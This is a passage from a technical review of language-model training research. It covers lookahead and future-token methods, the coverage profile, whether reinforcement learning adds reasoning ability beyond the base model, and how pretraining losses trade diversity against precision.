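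Stored geometry may also complicate the argument about sibling pairs. If training gives the children of one parent similar vectors, a model could pair two siblings that never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may be why next-token training produced any originality on these tasks.

Reversing the order solved the path-star task, but it can't be a general solution. It would help with sibling discovery, where the parent could come first. In the other three tasks, though, no token has a special role, and every order leaves some tokens that depend on later ones.

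### Randomness at the input

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a different way to vary outputs. They put an unrelated string of random characters, called a seed, in front of each training example. When the model wrote an answer, they gave it a new seed.

Even with greedy decoding, different seeds led to different valid answers, and longer seeds gave higher originality scores. Without seeds, Gemma 2B scored almost zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept producing the same few outputs. Seeds raised the scores by making the outputs more varied, not by reducing copying.

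This is odd, because a perfect next-token predictor would ignore the seed. The seed carries no information about the example, so the right probabilities are the same after every seed, and greedy choice would always produce the same text. The method must therefore rely on some arbitrary connection the model has learned between seeds and examples. Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand how this connection leads to new and valid answers.

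They suggest that a seed might be useful because it may let the model settle on one plan at the start and work out only the tokens for that plan. When a model samples its first token in the ordinary way, the token's probability has to combine all the plans that begin with it, as B's probability combined six texts in the A/B tree.

The comparison with temperature sampling is less clear for the smaller transformer. On the discovery tasks, seeds did better only when top-k sampling limited the choice to 50 tokens, fewer than the number of possible nodes. Seeds also require special training, and the paper doesn't show that they help with realistic text.

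### Giving the model information about the future

Teacherless training makes the model predict later tokens without the real text that would make them easy to predict. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps that text and inserts a copy of some later tokens, enclosed between two special markers, before the difficult choice. In the path-star example, the training answer might become 10, [8], 35, 8, 52, where the brackets stand for the markers.

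The model now has to predict 8 immediately after 10, which takes one step back from the goal. With 8 in its prefix, it can find 35 with one more step. The inserted token splits a two-step problem into two single steps, each with its own loss. The network stays almost the same, and the only change to the next-token loss is that it ignores the opening marker, because the model shouldn't have to predict where the researchers chose to put it. Training also includes unaltered examples so that the model can still write normally.

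On graphs with 2, 5 or 20 paths of five nodes each, accuracy rose from the level of guessing to 100%. This held even when the model wrote the path directly, without stating a later node first, so what it learned from the altered examples carried over to ordinary generation. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing when the model wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal. Longer paths therefore seem to need the extra step in the output as well as in training.

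Thankaraj and colleagues also tested a standard graph algorithm that finds groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. The training data already included the algorithm's intermediate steps. On the largest graphs, with 15 nodes, inserting randomly chosen later steps raised accuracy from 27% to 48%, even when the model wrote its answer in the ordinary way. Inserting them did not help on the smallest graphs, which next-token training already solved.

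Latent lookahead, a method from Noci and colleagues, previews later tokens inside the network. Before the model chooses a token, it feeds its hidden vector back into its input, computes another, and repeats this several times. Training scores the first vector on how well it predicts the next token, the second on the token after that, and so on. The vectors can also influence one another in both directions, so information about a later token can change the prediction of the next one.

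Sudoku shows why this might help. The first blank in a row may allow either 1 or 3, but if a later blank allows only 3, the first must be 1. A model that immediately fills in the first blank has to work this out in a single pass.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. In one of them, ProsQA, the model must identify which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node. As a control, they used pause tokens, dummy tokens that give the model the same amount of extra room in its context without requiring it to predict later text.

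| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The improvement on mazes is too small to mean much, since the first and last columns differ by only six of about 200 test mazes. Lookahead greatly improved the score on the full-size Sudoku, while pause tokens didn't improve it. More layers don't explain the gain either, since an ordinary transformer with 32 layers scored 80.0% on the small Sudoku, well below the two-layer model with lookahead.

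Further controls suggest that the extra computation and the future targets both contribute. A version that fed its vectors back but didn't score the intermediate ones on future tokens did better than ordinary training. So did a version that predicted several future tokens from one vector, but its accuracy levelled off as the number of tokens grew, while latent lookahead kept improving. Latent lookahead is slower because each training update requires one pass through the network per step of lookahead, and the model also needs the extra steps when it generates text.

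### What carries over to ordinary text

The gains are much smaller when researchers add these methods to models that have already trained on ordinary text. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on general instructions and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BBH):

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lookahead of 4 steps | Lookahead of 6 steps |
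|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.0% | 39.0% | 37.9% |
| AQuA | 24.0% | 23.0% | 26.8% |
| BBH | 18.2% | 18.7% | 18.3% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and all three AQuA scores are close to that. Each model was trained only once, which makes gaps of a point or so hard to interpret. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on GSM8K and didn't improve on Sudoku.

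Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would leave less for latent lookahead to add. That doesn't fit the Sudoku result very well, since the pretrained Qwen model was poor at Sudoku and stayed poor. Noci and colleagues also say that pretrained models seem to have trouble learning the new behaviour. Using latent lookahead throughout pretraining would be a better test, but they leave this to future work.

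Nagarajan and colleagues tried teacherless training on news summaries, using GPT-2 models of several sizes. It consistently improved the summaries' overlap with human ones. At the same level of overlap, larger models trained this way also wrote slightly more varied summaries on one of the two datasets. The gain in variety wasn't always noticeable on the other dataset and didn't appear in smaller models. A summary has to stick to its source, so this isn't a strong test of originality. Thankaraj and colleagues report that inserting future text, such as a statement of what should happen in a later sentence, also improves story generation. This also lets a user supply the goal, so some of the benefit may come from control over the story rather than better planning by the model.

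The effect of multi-token prediction seems to depend on model size. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made models with around 300 million weights worse. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used a version of it in a large language model, adding modules that predict later tokens during training. According to Noci and colleagues, the model generates text without these modules, so their predictions affect only what the main network learns.

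Another reason to expect smaller gains on ordinary text is that its examples vary much more in difficulty. In the path-star experiments, every training example has the same shape and difficulty, so by Frydenlund's account a model that can't solve the full problem has no easier versions to learn from. With ordinary text, a model can learn to choose "an" to fit a coming "elephant" before it learns to prepare for a rhyme at the end of a line, and base models do learn to write towards a rhyme.

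This doesn't guarantee that the easier versions exist for every kind of planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story where a hero's friend turns against him and later proves to have been a double agent. The writer must have planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the finished story predicts the explanation with the betrayal already in its input, so it may learn to write surprising events and then invent reasons for them. This is a conjecture that they did not test.

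## Can sampling and reinforcement learning reach continuations that pretraining left unlikely?

A model that has learned only to guess among the five paths of a path-star graph picks the right one about a fifth of the time. If it samples 20 answers, at least one will be right about 99% of the time, and a program that can check the answers will find it, even though the model never learned to look ahead. This works because the right path is among the model's likely outputs.

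The method is called best-of-N. It draws N responses and keeps the one that a scoring rule rates highest. With a perfect checker as the rule, it succeeds whenever at least one response is correct. If the correct responses have a total probability of p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Probability of a correct response | 16 samples | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
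| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000016 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

Reinforcement learning also scores only what the model samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, draws a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a correct response has a probability of 0.001, about one group in 63 contains one. At 0.000001, it is one group in 62,500. (Energy-Based Fine-Tuning also learns from rollouts, but it rewards partial resemblance to real text, so it doesn't have to wait for a fully correct one.)

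### The coverage profile

Coverage is how reliably a model gives good responses enough probability for a limited number of samples to find one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when next-token training produces it. Their measure, the coverage profile, is

Cov_N = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N )

where x is a prompt, π is the distribution of the data, π̂ is the model, and y is a response drawn from the data. It is the share of real responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. Despite the name, a lower value is better. A response with a probability of 0.10 in the data and 0.001 under the model has a ratio of 100, so it counts as missed at N = 50 but not at N = 1,000.

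Chen and colleagues prove that this number determines how well best-of-N can do, up to constant factors. Suppose a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, and the model misses a share ε of the data's responses at the level N/10. Best-of-N with about N samples then fails on roughly 10ε of the prompts, or 5% if ε is 0.005.

The calculation assumes that the data already contain good responses with a reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues make this assumption throughout, and say there is little hope for next-token training without it. Their theory is therefore about whether a model keeps those responses, and doesn't cover whether it can find a kind of solution that the data lack.

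### Why the loss is a poor guide to coverage

The KL divergence between the data and the model is the average of log(π/π̂) over real responses, and the coverage profile is how often that logarithm reaches log N. A quantity with a small average can't be large very often, which gives the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

for any N above e. With a KL divergence of 2 and N = 1,000, the model misses at most 34% of responses.

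But this KL divergence covers the whole response, so it adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 2 for a response of 200 tokens and 20 for one of 2,000. At 20, the bound for N = 1,000 is above 1, so it is useless. Bringing it back to 34% would take an N of about 10²⁶, so best-of-N would be impractical for long answers if the bound described real models.

The coverage profile can be small even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average, and a model is trained on 500 flips. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no heads, in which case the best fit to the data gives heads a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But heads make up only 0.1% of real flips, so the coverage profile is just 0.001 at every N. With many more flips, the sample will usually contain enough heads to estimate their probability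 within a factor of two, which makes the coverage profile zero for every N above 2.

The main theorem extends this to language models. It assumes that some available model matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the lowest loss on n responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage profile is then at most on the order of

A / (n log N) + (B + log(1/δ)) / n

A is the logarithm of the number of different models that training can choose from, counting even small differences in their log-probabilities. B counts only differences on the order of log N, so it is much smaller. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, and its first term shrinks as N grows. Chen and colleagues summarise this as coverage generalising faster than the loss.

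The proof relies on the large log loss that each miss adds. Suppose a model misses 500 of 10,000 training responses at N = 1,000. Each miss adds at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the model's loss compared with the true distribution, for a total of at least about 3,450. The model can offset only a little of this by giving other training responses more than their true probability, because its probabilities must add up to one. A model with that many misses therefore can't have the lowest loss. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate on every response, as a bound on the KL divergence would.

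Text length can still matter through A and B if longer texts need a richer set of models, and it can also matter through the optimiser. For a simplified language model with fixed features, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of ordinary gradient descent can make the coverage profile grow in proportion to text length. Normalising each update by the size of its gradient removes this dependence. They suggest, "somewhat speculatively", that Adam, the optimiser family used to train most language models, has a similar benefit.

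They also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers. Of these graphs, 94% were easy and the rest were too hard to learn from the available examples. The KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed constant, because the coverage profile counts a hard graph as one miss however long its path is, whereas each extra layer of a hard graph adds to the KL divergence.

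### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

In another graph experiment, the loss kept improving after coverage had begun to worsen. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on a mixture in which 90% of the graphs were of one kind and 10% of another. Every graph had four valid paths, and a rule determined which one the training answer used. The rule was reversed for the rare kind, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart during fine-tuning. The KL divergence fell throughout, but the coverage profile fell at first and then rose again as the model fit the common kind at the expense of the rare one.

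A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If the model follows each rule half the time, its average loss is 0.69, and eight samples contain the right path 99.6% of the time for both kinds of graph. If it follows the common kind's rule 90% of the time and the rare kind's rule 10%, its average loss drops to 0.33, the lowest possible for a model that can't tell the kinds apart. But eight samples then contain the right path for the rare kind only 57% of the time. So the version with the lowest loss may be a worse starting point for sampling or reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues propose comparing saved versions by counting the responses to which each gives far less probability than another version does. In this experiment, the versions chosen this way were better for best-of-N.

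They acknowledge that the link to reinforcement learning is looser than the link to best-of-N, since nobody knows the minimum that reinforcement learning needs from its starting model. Their measure is also stricter than many tasks require, because it applies to whole responses. A mathematics problem may have thousands of acceptable derivations of the same answer, and a model that misses most of them can still find one.

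### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute by giving base models many more attempts than usual. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. A made-up pair of problems shows why the value of k matters:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
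|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.001 | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions about images led to the same conclusion.

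A model can get a numerical answer right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and at least one response had valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did this for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the base model did it for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the base models' results.

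Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach but didn't add new ones. Distillation from a stronger teacher, however, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. This makes sense if the limit depends on where the training text comes from, since a teacher can supply responses that the student would almost never sample.

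*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this conclusion on a smaller scale. The study took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning, and sampled 64 responses to each from the base model. The base model solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was correct 23.5% of the time, so the base model could already solve these problems fairly often, and the result is only weak evidence about harder ones. The study also found that much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, and that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

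Others disagree, arguing that reinforcement learning can discover solutions that are new to the model, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The survey also describes the opposing argument that reinforcement learning never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, that argument proves nothing, because softmax gives every token some probability, so no token is outside the distribution. The important questions are how unlikely a continuation was under the base model and whether training had a way to reach it.

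*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give models new abilities. A hypothetical example shows how a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could do this. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 0.001. A correct solution then has a probability of one in a million, so training on this problem alone would almost never find one. But if some easier problems need only the first step and others only the second, the model will take each step about once in 1,000 samples. Once reinforcement learning has raised both probabilities to 0.5, the model has a one-in-four chance of solving the hard problem. The training never sampled a solution to that problem from the base model, but relied on the shared weights to carry over what the model had learned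 from the easier ones.

In this example, both sides would be partly right, because the base model could produce each step but not the combination. The survey similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the model's choices on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

The pass@k results also depend on the decoding rule. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so a token outside the top 95% of probability mass could never appear, however many samples they drew. A low temperature also removes more variety from a model that has already concentrated its probability. Yue and colleagues did test other temperatures, but a trained model that fails 256 times under one rule may still be able to produce the solution under another.

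### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a response where reinforcement learning matters. They ran their tests on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, and a version they had trained with GRPO. In their main test, both models read the same prefix at every step. If their most probable next tokens matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, it used the trained model's choice.

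| Source of the tokens | Solved with 1 sample | Solved in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning with one sample. The trained model's usual opening word alone recovered about a third. To test whether the benefit came merely from not sampling at the difficult positions, the researchers kept that opening word and used the base model's most probable token at those positions. Accuracy was 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose.

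Sharpening whole texts, which had worked for Karan and Du, helped here on the easier MATH-500 problems but not on AIME. It raised the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 points. Across eight runs, however, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with sharpening and 408 with ordinary sampling, so sharpening made it more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. On AIME, where responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, sharpening gave no consistent gain, and responses more often ended in repetition or without an answer. Reinforcement learning evidently does more than favour responses that are already likely under the base model.

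The experiment is evidence that the base model could carry out most of the reasoning once something else had chosen the direction. It is weaker evidence about how likely the base model was to write the solutions on its own. The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but the mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 of them came from the trained model. If the base model had a 0.3 probability of making each of those choices, it would make all of them in about one attempt in 10¹³¹. This doesn't prove that the solutions were out of reach, because many other sequences of choices could also lead to the right answer.

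Reinforcement learning had also made the model's responses less varied. In 16 responses to a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model used 3.2. Mixing the two models kept more of the variety. With 256 samples per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Both had the same number of attempts, but the mixture used more compute because it has to run both models at every step. Zhang and colleagues present the mixture as a diagnostic tool.

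### Should pretraining favour diversity or precision?

If reinforcement learning can use only what a model samples, a more varied base model might be a better starting point. Wu and colleagues tested this in *Diversity or Precision?* by changing the pretraining loss. The standard loss is equivalent to a one-token policy gradient in which the observed token earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it. They raised this reward to the power (1 − p)^β. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the ordinary reward is 2. Setting β to −0.25 increases it to 2.28, which pushes the model harder towards the observed token, while setting β to 0.5 reduces it to 1.63, which leaves the model's probability more spread out.

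Two other versions kept the ordinary reward for the observed token but changed the zero reward for some of the other tokens. One gave −0.1 to every unobserved token outside the model's 100 highest-ranked tokens. The other gave 0.1 to every unobserved token within those 100.

They trained a model with 4 billion weights, and two with 10 and 20 billion that use only a small part of their weights for each token. Each one read 600 billion tokens and then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The versions predicted text about equally well after pretraining. These are their final average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

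| Pretraining loss | 4 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5% | 14.4% | 34.8% |
| Stronger push towards the observed token | 21.3% | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| Weaker push towards the observed token | 21.4% | 14.5% | 32.4% |
| Penalty for tokens outside the top 100 | 21.3% | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| Reward for other tokens in the top 100 | 21.2% | 14.7% | 34.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that precision gives reinforcement learning a better space to explore. Results from the two larger models support this, as the two versions that favour precision scored 1.2 to 2.1 points higher than the ordinary loss. At 4 billion weights, the four altered versions finished within 0.2 points of one another. The differences are small, given only one training run per setting. The order at 20 billion weights also changed with 64 samples per problem. The version with the weaker push had the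 lowest accuracy but solved the most problems at least once, 68.0% compared with 67.5% for the stronger push.

Precision could improve coverage by reducing the small share of probability that goes to senseless tokens. If that share is 3% at each position, ordinary sampling avoids such tokens throughout a 1,000-token solution about six times in 100 trillion attempts. At 1%, it does so about once in 23,000 attempts. Models can recover from some bad tokens, and truncated sampling removes many of them, so the real effect must be much smaller. By contrast, spreading probability over more tokens adds useful variety only if those tokens can lead to good solutions. Models that started reinforcement learning with the more spread-out distribution also lost that variety rapidly in the early steps, and their responses became much shorter.

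### Keeping rare tokens available

Reinforcement learning can also remove options that pretraining supplied. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Base models give these words a low probability at many positions. When a response fails, GRPO lowers the probability of the tokens in it, including a "wait" that may have been useful. The word is then sampled less often, so successful responses have fewer chances to raise its probability again. Huang and colleagues found that training gradually eliminated these rare uses, and that accuracy stopped improving and then collapsed.

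Huang and colleagues' result can be true even though Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times. A model can learn to write "wait" almost every time in some places and almost never in others. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, the surviving uses of such words moved towards high probabilities.

The usual remedy for this collapse is a bonus for keeping probability spread out, but in these experiments the bonus made the collapse come sooner. It also raised the probability of words that made no sense in a solution, such as "cost" or "fine". Huang and colleagues instead protect only the rare tokens that look plausible. At each position, their method discards every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest to form a reference distribution. It then adds a forward KL penalty for departing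 from that reference. The penalty applies only when a token was among the least probable that the model sampled, survived the filter, and appeared in a response that scored below its group's average.

With this forward KL penalty, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method tested. Training of a 32-billion-weight model stayed stable for about 3,000 steps. Forward KL heavily penalises probabilities near zero, so it stops reinforcement learning from eliminating plausible options. It doesn't protect good tokens that fall below the 2% filter, so the method preserves continuations the base model already finds plausible but doesn't add new ones.

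### What frontier results in mathematics can show

The strongest AI systems of 2026 solve much harder mathematics than AIME problems. When one of them produces a correct proof that nobody had written before, it shows that starting with next-token training doesn't permanently confine a system to repeating known solutions. The proof doesn't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because these systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and long computation on each problem, and the finished proof doesn't show how much each contributed.

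A system can reach very unlikely text through long computation alone if it can check its work along the way. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and a base model finds each one with probability 0.1 when the earlier steps are correct. The model then writes the complete proof in one attempt with probability 10⁻²⁰, so best-of-N with a checker for finished proofs would need about 10²⁰ attempts. If the system can check each step before going on, it needs about ten attempts per step, or about 200 in all.

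Separating the contributions would require running the base model with the same tools, checks and number of attempts as the finished system. Zhang and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they had both versions of a small model and problems with short answers. For a frontier result, outsiders would also need to know how many problems the system attempted. Solving ten problems out of 12 is a much higher success rate than solving ten out of 10,000, although the system reached ten solutions in either case.

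The evidence against new abilities doesn't transfer easily to these systems either. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights and the training methods of early 2025. They suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment over many turns might overcome the limit they had found.
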